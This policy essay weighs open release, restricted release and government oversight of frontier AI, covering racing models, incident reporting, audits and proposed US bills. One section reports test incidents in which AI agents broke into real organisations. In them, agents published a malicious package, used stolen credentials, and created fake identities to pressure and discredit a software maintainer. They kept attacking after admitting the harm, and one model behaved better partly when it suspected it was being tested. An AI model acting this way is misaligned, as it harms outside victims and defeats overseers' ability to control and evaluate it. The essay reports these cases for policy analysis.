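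Biology may be much less favourable to open release. Amodei worries that AI could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with easily obtained materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, and that physical materials are easier to control than knowledge. He would change his approach if harmful examples began to appear. That would be too late if the first example were a pandemic, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are released.

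The July letter supporting open-weight models claimed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei disputed this and thought the opposite was at least as likely. He wanted mandatory tests to settle the question for each sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He said the tests would need to be global, so even the Chinese government would have to agree to them.

More holders can also make it harder for one of them to dominate the rest. Suppose one holder tries to seize power, and each of the others has an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping the attempt. The attempt succeeds half the time with one rival and about 6 per cent of the time with four. Going from five holders to 500 would cut that 6 per cent to almost zero, but if each holder had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, it would also raise the risk of a disaster from 5 to 99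 per cent.

With these invented numbers, a few holders are safer than one or hundreds, provided they are independent. Five American AI companies may not be independent, because they are all subject to the same government.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was nearly the opposite of open release. Under *Project Glasswing*, eleven launch partners could use the model for defensive work: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

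Anthropic chose the participants, but the White House objected when the company planned to add about 70 more, for a total of roughly 120. Its reasons were security and a shortage of compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional participants with the government. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that officials were also seeking access to Mythos for federal agencies while trying to blacklist the company as a supply-chain risk.

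On 2 June, after weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government, Anthropic announced about 150 more participants in Project Glasswing, in over 15 countries. They included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any participant's software could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. The announcement mentions no way for an organisation to appeal if Anthropic turns it down.

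By then the original participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Public weights would have let attackers find them too, before anyone fixed them. On the day of the launch, the independent developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the most advanced cyber tools, but only about 200 had access to Mythos Preview. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and gained a head start over competitors that Anthropic had not selected.

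Konwinski objects more broadly that a few private companies now decide who can work at the frontier and what research they can do. He says universities have little access to the most advanced systems, even though their research helped make them possible. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so its control over this capability would be temporary. But a company that kept its lead could make the same kind of decision about each new model.

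### Staged access and a research commons

Developers can also widen access in stages. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic later released one model in two versions. Fable 5.1 was open to anyone, and it declined high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passed them to another model. Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards, was available to vetted defenders and researchers. A developer could go further and publish the weights once defenders had fixed the most serious flaws.

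Staged access would give a company less discretion if an independent body set the criteria, heard appeals and fixed a date for the next stage. Staged access would still work only while rivals held back comparable models. If another developer released similar weights after three months, a planned six-month head start for defenders would last only three.

Konwinski wants a research commons, where scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would help pay for it. He admits it could not match the largest private budgets, but hopes limited resources would push researchers towards ideas the companies had overlooked.

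At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, about 40 times the budget of a compute commons with $1 billion a year. A commons of that size could still study open models and test companies' safety claims, because both need far less compute than developing a frontier model. Whoever allocated its compute would decide who could do research, so several independent funders would make it harder for one government or company to shut out its critics.

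## The case for government oversight

Open models and rival companies give people an alternative to a company they distrust, but do little for someone who is harmed by a company's AI without ever having dealt with the company. Supporters of oversight argue that companies have too little reason to protect such people, that competition makes companies even less careful, and that executives have no mandate to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

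### Harm that companies would not pay for

The economic argument runs as follows:

1. A company takes a precaution if it costs less than the losses the company expects to avoid.
2. A company can lose no more than it owns, but an AI disaster could cost far more than that.
3. Companies will therefore skip some precautions that are worth their cost to society, unless a government requires them.

The gap in Ball's cyberattack example can also arise with a smaller disaster. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is $10 billion. If the company responsible could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would turn down a $3 billion precaution that removed the risk, although society would be $7 billion better off with it.

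If a disaster has probability p and would cause harm H, society would want the company to spend up to p × H on preventing it. But if the company can pay at most A, and H is larger than A, it will spend only up to p × A, because any harm beyond A adds nothing to what it pays.

If the worst possible harm were $50 billion, this company could pay for all of it and the gap would disappear. So the argument is a much stronger case for rules against catastrophes than for rules about biased or mistaken answers. It also assumes that companies care only about money, but executives may have other reasons to avoid a disaster that could kill them too.

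### Racing and safety

Competition provides a second argument:

1. Precautions use up time, money and compute.
2. Whoever builds the most capable AI first gains a great deal at its rivals' expense.
3. Each company therefore has a reason to cut precautions, even if all of them would prefer that everyone kept them.
4. Removing that reason takes an authority that can bind every competitor.

Safety precautions take substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. A rival without such a system could use that compute for its next model. In *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes this harder.

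*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a mathematical model. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e measures enmity, and when e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

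Suppose the teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut has made its AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

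s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety falls as n rises because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

The results also depend on what the teams know about each other. The table shows the chance of disaster when e is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas. By dropping all its precautions, a team can make up for the largest difference in capability if μ is 1, but only a tenth of that difference if μ is 10.

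| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts back on safety if it sees a rival close behind. AI companies are probably closest to the public case, since they can use benchmarks to see roughly where their competitors stand.

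Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. That would also concentrate power, and their model leaves out what the winner does with its AI. A binding minimum safety standard could avoid this trade-off. If every team had to keep its safety level, s, at 0.9 or above, the chance of disaster in the model could not exceed 10 per cent, however many teams there were. Enforcing the standard would require a way to measure safety, which the model assumes is possible.

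The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new models every few months and often overtake each other. Newer research reaches a different conclusion about secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The paper also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those firms towards speed, as Armstrong and colleagues would expect.

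*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence, linking unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to what the opponent does. But the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and unsafe players in the game endangered only themselves, whereas an AI company can put everyone else at risk.

### Decisions nobody voted on

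The democratic argument would apply even to a careful monopolist:

1. AI executives decide how much risk to impose on outsiders, and who may use very powerful technology.
2. In a democracy, people who make decisions like these should answer to the public.
3. AI executives answer mainly to their boards and investors.
4. Elected institutions should therefore set the limits.

When a *60 Minutes* interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." OpenAI also accepts much of the argument. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says governments must determine the rules, not companies acting alone. Under its plan, however, a federal body would examine the most capable models but could not block them, so each company would still decide whether to release its own. The public would learn much more about the most important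 decisions but would still not control them.

AI executives are unelected, but so are car manufacturers, newspaper editors and most regulators. Supporters of oversight usually answer that voters can replace the legislators who give a regulator its powers, and courts can overrule the regulator, while outsiders have no comparable control over an AI executive. This answer is good only where those checks work. It supports a law that defines what officials may do, but not informal pressure like that which the White House put on AI companies in June 2026.

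### Models that attacked outsiders during tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. In each test, Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

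In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. Claude obtained a security company's credentials from one of them and used these to get further into that company's systems. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. It withdrew this explanation in September. When its researchers edited the record of the run to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this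 severe.

Other developers had similar failures. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Anthropic voluntarily looked for these incidents and published them, and it corrected an account that had been too favourable to itself. This was a success for self-regulation, but at least two victims learned of the break-ins only because the company responsible chose to investigate and tell them.

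The UK government's testers also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* says they ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions and Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

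In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer, and that the agent then used another fake account to try to discredit him. AISI found no resulting harm.

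Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this attack offline for AISI. They started just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, if asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

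Six of the seven models in the replay frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test.

A developer or an inspector therefore cannot establish that a model is safe by asking it what it would do. The replay also relied on access to the models' full reasoning, which a company can refuse to give an outsider unless a law requires it. Somebody needs to check government testers too, because they can also put strangers at risk. In the original exercise, AISI deliberately left internet access on, and nobody was monitoring the agents closely as they worked. AISI admits that it did not reconsider internet access quickly enough as models improved.

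### What OpenAI did without an order

Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's officials were "caught unaware" by the Hugging Face attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the models had hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. The company also isolated its test environments more strictly and told staff to stop any activity that triggered the most serious kind of alarm unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

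Problems continued after the new measures. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted training again in September, after reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. A few days later, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests.

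These decisions were expensive, and they count against any claim that competitive pressure always overrides caution. OpenAI gave up a planned product while its rivals were free to continue. Still, both pauses followed incidents involving outside systems, and OpenAI alone decided what it had to fix before it resumed. Condon notes that lawmakers were also urging AI companies to slow down, so the prospect of regulation may have made self-regulation stricter.

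The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. This is what one would expect, given the race argument, from companies willing to slow down if their rivals had to as well. President Trump replied that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", citing its lead over China.

### Amodei's case for going beyond transparency

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly supported laws that required disclosure. In his June essay, Amodei explains that nobody had known exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have missed the worst risks while creating pointless work. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy. He says a company with a rigid list of requirements for future models could easily spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on the ones that mattered little. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators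 could use to write narrower laws.

Amodei thinks Mythos Preview provided that evidence. He now compares frontier AI to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He argues that the government should be able to block or reverse a model's release, but only for a few specific dangers and with protection against political favouritism. He expects to want stricter controls if AI becomes more like weapons-grade nuclear material.

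His case against relying on disclosure is stronger than he knew when he published the essay. Claude models had already broken into outside systems in January and April, but Anthropic did not discover this until the summer, so it could not have disclosed the break-ins earlier.

A power to block releases would not have prevented the break-ins either, because they happened during tests. The security standards in Amodei's proposal are mainly meant to prevent the theft of model weights. The summer's incidents are a better argument for rules on how companies contain and monitor AI agents before release.

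### Critics of the companies and their rules

Some supporters of oversight distrust any rules that AI companies help to design. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former antitrust official, argue that large technology firms chose to profit from invading people's privacy and spreading misinformation, and that this harmed society. They add that many of the same firms now control AI. They want an expert federal agency to set standards of conduct, and they want fair terms of access for businesses that depend on these firms' models and cloud services.

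Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, reaches a similar conclusion. In *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he argues that regulating social media late let a few companies entrench their power, and that a hands-off policy would repeat the mistake with AI.

Yann LeCun, by contrast, thinks Anthropic's warnings are themselves a bid for control. When Anthropic reported a large AI-run cyberattack in November 2025, he accused it of using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence". LeCun still worked for Meta, which released open models, so he had an interest in the matter too.

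Wheeler and Baer's agency would need a legal right to inspect companies' records and the staff to understand them. Most of what the public knows about the Claude break-ins comes from Anthropic, and an agency that depended on companies for its information would struggle to write rules independently of them.

### Liability, insurance and reputation

Opponents of new rules reply that companies already have good reasons to be careful, including liability. Liability has an important advantage because no official can use a damages claim to hold up a rival's or critic's product in advance. But victims can sue only if they know who harmed them, and two of the organisations that Claude entered did not know anything had happened.

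Insurance can narrow the gap between the harm a company might cause and what it can pay. In the example of the $3 billion precaution, if the company and its insurers could together pay $300 billion, the expected loss would rise to $3 billion. That would be enough to justify the precaution, provided that premiums reflected the risk. But bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so it has little financial reason to buy that much cover unless the law requires it. Insurers would also have to set premiums without past claims to guide them, because such disasters have never happened.

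Reputation works best when customers can compare companies. Without that comparison, it can favour companies that don't look for security incidents. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins and published what it found, which may make it look more dangerous than a company that never searched. Requiring every company to look for such incidents and report them would reduce this disadvantage.

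### What the public wants

Surveys taken before these incidents found broad support for regulation in the United States. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Eighty per cent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. The question did not specify what the rules would require or what benefits might be lost through delay, so the results are better evidence of people's priorities than of their support for any particular law.

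*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults from August 2024. Asked whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 58 per cent said not far enough and 21 per cent said too far. The survey also found that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

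## The tools of oversight and how each shifts power

Many Americans want more regulation of AI but doubt that their government can do it well, so it matters which powers officials would get. In December 2026, American law on frontier AI consisted mostly of disclosure and incident-reporting requirements in a few states. Stronger tools existed in EU law, in voluntary agreements with the White House and in bills that Congress had not passed.

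### Disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When one of these larger developers releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

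The company writes its own framework and decides whether a model is safe enough. Once it publishes the framework, it has to follow it. The state's attorney general can sue over broken promises and misleading statements, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. At the revenue Kahn reported for August 2026, Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes. A company can also limit its exposure to penalties by making few commitments. The law's main effect is to let journalists, researchers and customers compare what companies say they do.

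New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and has a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversee them. Illinois has passed a law too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, inform businesses that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

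These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, 3 per cent would be nearly $2 billion. The company can appeal to the EU's courts, but the Commission both interprets the duties and punishes breaches. This gives its officials much more power than California's attorney general, who has to persuade a judge.

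### Incident reporting

California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also allow 72 hours and would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the reports.

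What a company must report depends on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in the summer injured nobody, so they probably would not have qualified on that ground. The FRONTIER Act drops this condition, but its 72-hour reporting period starts only when the company has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, and Anthropic didn't discover the January and April break-ins until months later. The bill would require large developers to explain how they identify incidents. It would not require them to search their records thoroughly, though officials could add that requirement through regulations.

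The reports would be confidential. Congress would get an anonymised summary each year, starting by January 2028, and state attorneys general could ask to see the original reports. The bill doesn't require a company to notify people harmed by its model. Such incident reporting mostly benefits officials, who would learn more about the industry's failures than any other outsider.

Officials would also depend on employees to report incidents that a company had concealed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, points out that anyone can submit a confidential report under it, but that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections that were in their June draft. An engineer who reported a concealed break-in could lose their job for it.

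### Audits by outsiders

An audit can check whether a company follows its own rules, or whether those rules are good enough. The July bill would require both, depending on the company's size.

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. If it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, it would also need an *independent verification organisation*, a private evaluator licensed by the government, to judge whether its precautions were adequate.

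The bill calls precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That gives the evaluator wide discretion, since it might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. The evaluator would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not hold back an unwelcome report. The evaluator could not stop a model itself, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

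Companies would choose and pay their evaluators, an arrangement LawAI objects to in other proposals. The bill tries to address this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing the licence. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the company had failed to act. But people harmed by the model could sue the evaluator only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Evaluators would therefore have much more reason to fear the Under Secretary than the courts.

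It is also unclear how anyone would do this work. In a markup of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that the proposed audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist. This lack of established methods would give the Under Secretary considerable influence under the July bill, because applicants for a licence would have to submit their methods for approval. The duty to hire an evaluator would start a year after the government had licensed one with room for clients, so it would never start if the Under Secretary licensed nobody.

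For now, federal policy on audits relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

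The accord had no deadlines until December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also promised minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

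The companies negotiated these dates with a White House task force that adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force. Company executives keep formal authority, but intelligence officials gain influence that no statute defines. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), safety and consumer groups complained that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. The groups wanted mandatory, independent audits and safety standards written by the government.

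### Testing before release

Executive Order 14409 provides for a 30-day review of AI models, but the government has classified the threshold for which models it wants to see and has not published its review framework. Because the review is voluntary, a company that disagrees with the result has no formal decision to appeal. Outsiders who don't know the standard cannot compare how officials treated different companies, so Dean Ball's complaint that the review had become licensing in practice is hard to test.

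Two bills from late 2026 would make testing a legal requirement. Representative Sara Jacobs's office announced one of them, the SAFE AI Act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and it had become a discussion draft by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or even used them internally. Companies could no longer choose a lenient examiner. Evaluators would also see a model before it started doing the company's own research, whereas a test shortly before release would come too late for that.

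Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act relies on private evaluators but would require approval before any release of an advanced model. This is a licence, so a company would have to wait until officials decided. If officials only had a power to block releases, the company could go ahead unless they acted. Requiring a licence therefore shifts the advantage of delay from the company to the regulator.

The SAFE AI Act might take effect too late. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of its measures would apply only after 18 months. By then, if algorithmic efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a developer could match today's results with about a fifteenth of the compute.

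### Orders to correct or block a model

A regulator that finds a problem can often take steps short of banning the model. In the EU, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary. An order under the FRONTIER Act could also be limited to certain users or uses, or last only until the company added a safeguard. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Neither power could retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

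Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI, the government's testing centre, could order companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This would address the feedback loop that might let one company gain a growing lead over its rivals, but it would also let one agency control how fast an industry advances. CAISI would also need a reliable way to measure how fast capabilities were growing.

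The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for stopping a model:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The Secretary or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary conducts the hearing.
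3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order based on written findings.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with new findings each time.
5. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend it in court on any other grounds. Forty-five days is about half the lead over the best open-weight model that Raschka measured in December. The Secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts.

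The bill's requirement for technical evidence also has a gap, because it applies only if the department has published methods that bear on the danger. In that case, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official.

The bill also restricts the government. Its emergency procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue if officials informally pressured it on that ground. This is a serious protection, and existing law has nothing like it. But an administration could still limit a model for another stated reason, such as foreign access to a sensitive technology.

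Anthropic's own draft bill would have required the government to go to court before blocking a model. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, after the company had circulated it confidentially in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, in The Next Web, reports that officials would have had to show the court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies far better against an arbitrary official, but it would leave a dangerous model in use while the judge considered the evidence. Amodei's June proposal for a power to block models did not require the danger to be imminent.

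### The proposals compared

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, began as a bipartisan bill led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill was introduced and referred to committees on 23 July. Trahan revised it in November, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill of their own. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A duty this broad leaves judges to decide much of what it means. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

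| Proposal | Who evaluates models | How a model could be blocked | Stronger state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private evaluators | Commerce Secretary's order, with court review of final orders | Displaced on catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Private evaluators | Government order | Kept | Revised by Trahan |
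| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary's order | Kept | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Private evaluators | Refusal of the approval needed for release | Kept | Announced by Schiff |
| Senate negotiators' draft | In dispute | Government decision, open to challenge in federal court | Displaced | No text by mid-September |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators without a licence | Court ruling sought by the government | Some displaced | Anthropic promised to rewrite its wording on state laws |

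Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, because bills expire when a Congress ends.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability gives power to victims and courts instead of regulators, so an official who favoured a company could not protect it from every claim. Victims would still need to find out whose model harmed them, and keeping incident reports confidential would make that harder.

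### Which models the rules cover

Compute is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But the amount of compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed after t years to match a model that took 10^26 operations is

C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t

After one year this is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and after two years about 2.8 × 10^24. It falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after roughly 15 months, or after about 25 months if efficiency improves only threefold a year, as some lower estimates suggest.

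If SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act count compute as Kaplan does, most Claude models released in 2026 already fall outside both definitions of a frontier model because they used too little compute. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report on such a model, and the Secretary could not use the emergency procedure to stop it.

The FRONTIER Act makes this worse by letting officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. Yet the same section directs them to set the threshold to capture models that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms. If algorithms improve, that would usually mean lowering it.

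Raising the compute threshold would make sense if the law were meant to cover only the few most advanced developers, whose training runs might keep growing. A law aimed at a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, needs a threshold that falls over time. It would then cover more developers each year, including small firms and universities, as the capability became cheaper to develop. A legislature has to choose between these aims, because one compute threshold cannot serve both for long.

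California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them. In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold itself. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if the model is capable enough, and a company above the threshold can argue that its model is not dangerous. These rules are easier to keep current than a fixed threshold, but they give the Commission more discretion over whom it regulates.

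Thresholds based on revenue or spending can miss a small developer with a dangerous model, and they affect competition between large and small companies. A threshold based on capabilities comes closest to measuring the danger, and the Senate negotiators reportedly favour covering the models with the most advanced capabilities. But someone has to test a model before knowing whether the law applies to it. Officials could combine compute and capability thresholds, using compute to decide which models need a quick test and the test to decide which need full oversight. The compute threshold could then be low, since crossing it would only trigger the quick test.

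### Ways to divide the authority

Some proposals try to avoid giving one official control over the whole process. Amodei would accept either a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or a "regulatory markets" approach, in which the government authorises private evaluators and inspects their work. A company could then go to another evaluator if one treated it unfairly, but it could also choose the one most likely to approve its model, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Requiring evaluators to hold government licences reduces that danger but gives officials back some control. Anthropic's leaked bill did not include such licences, which would have left companies with more influence over who judged them.

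Demis Hassabis modeled his proposal on FINRA, which brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve most of its rules. A member that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

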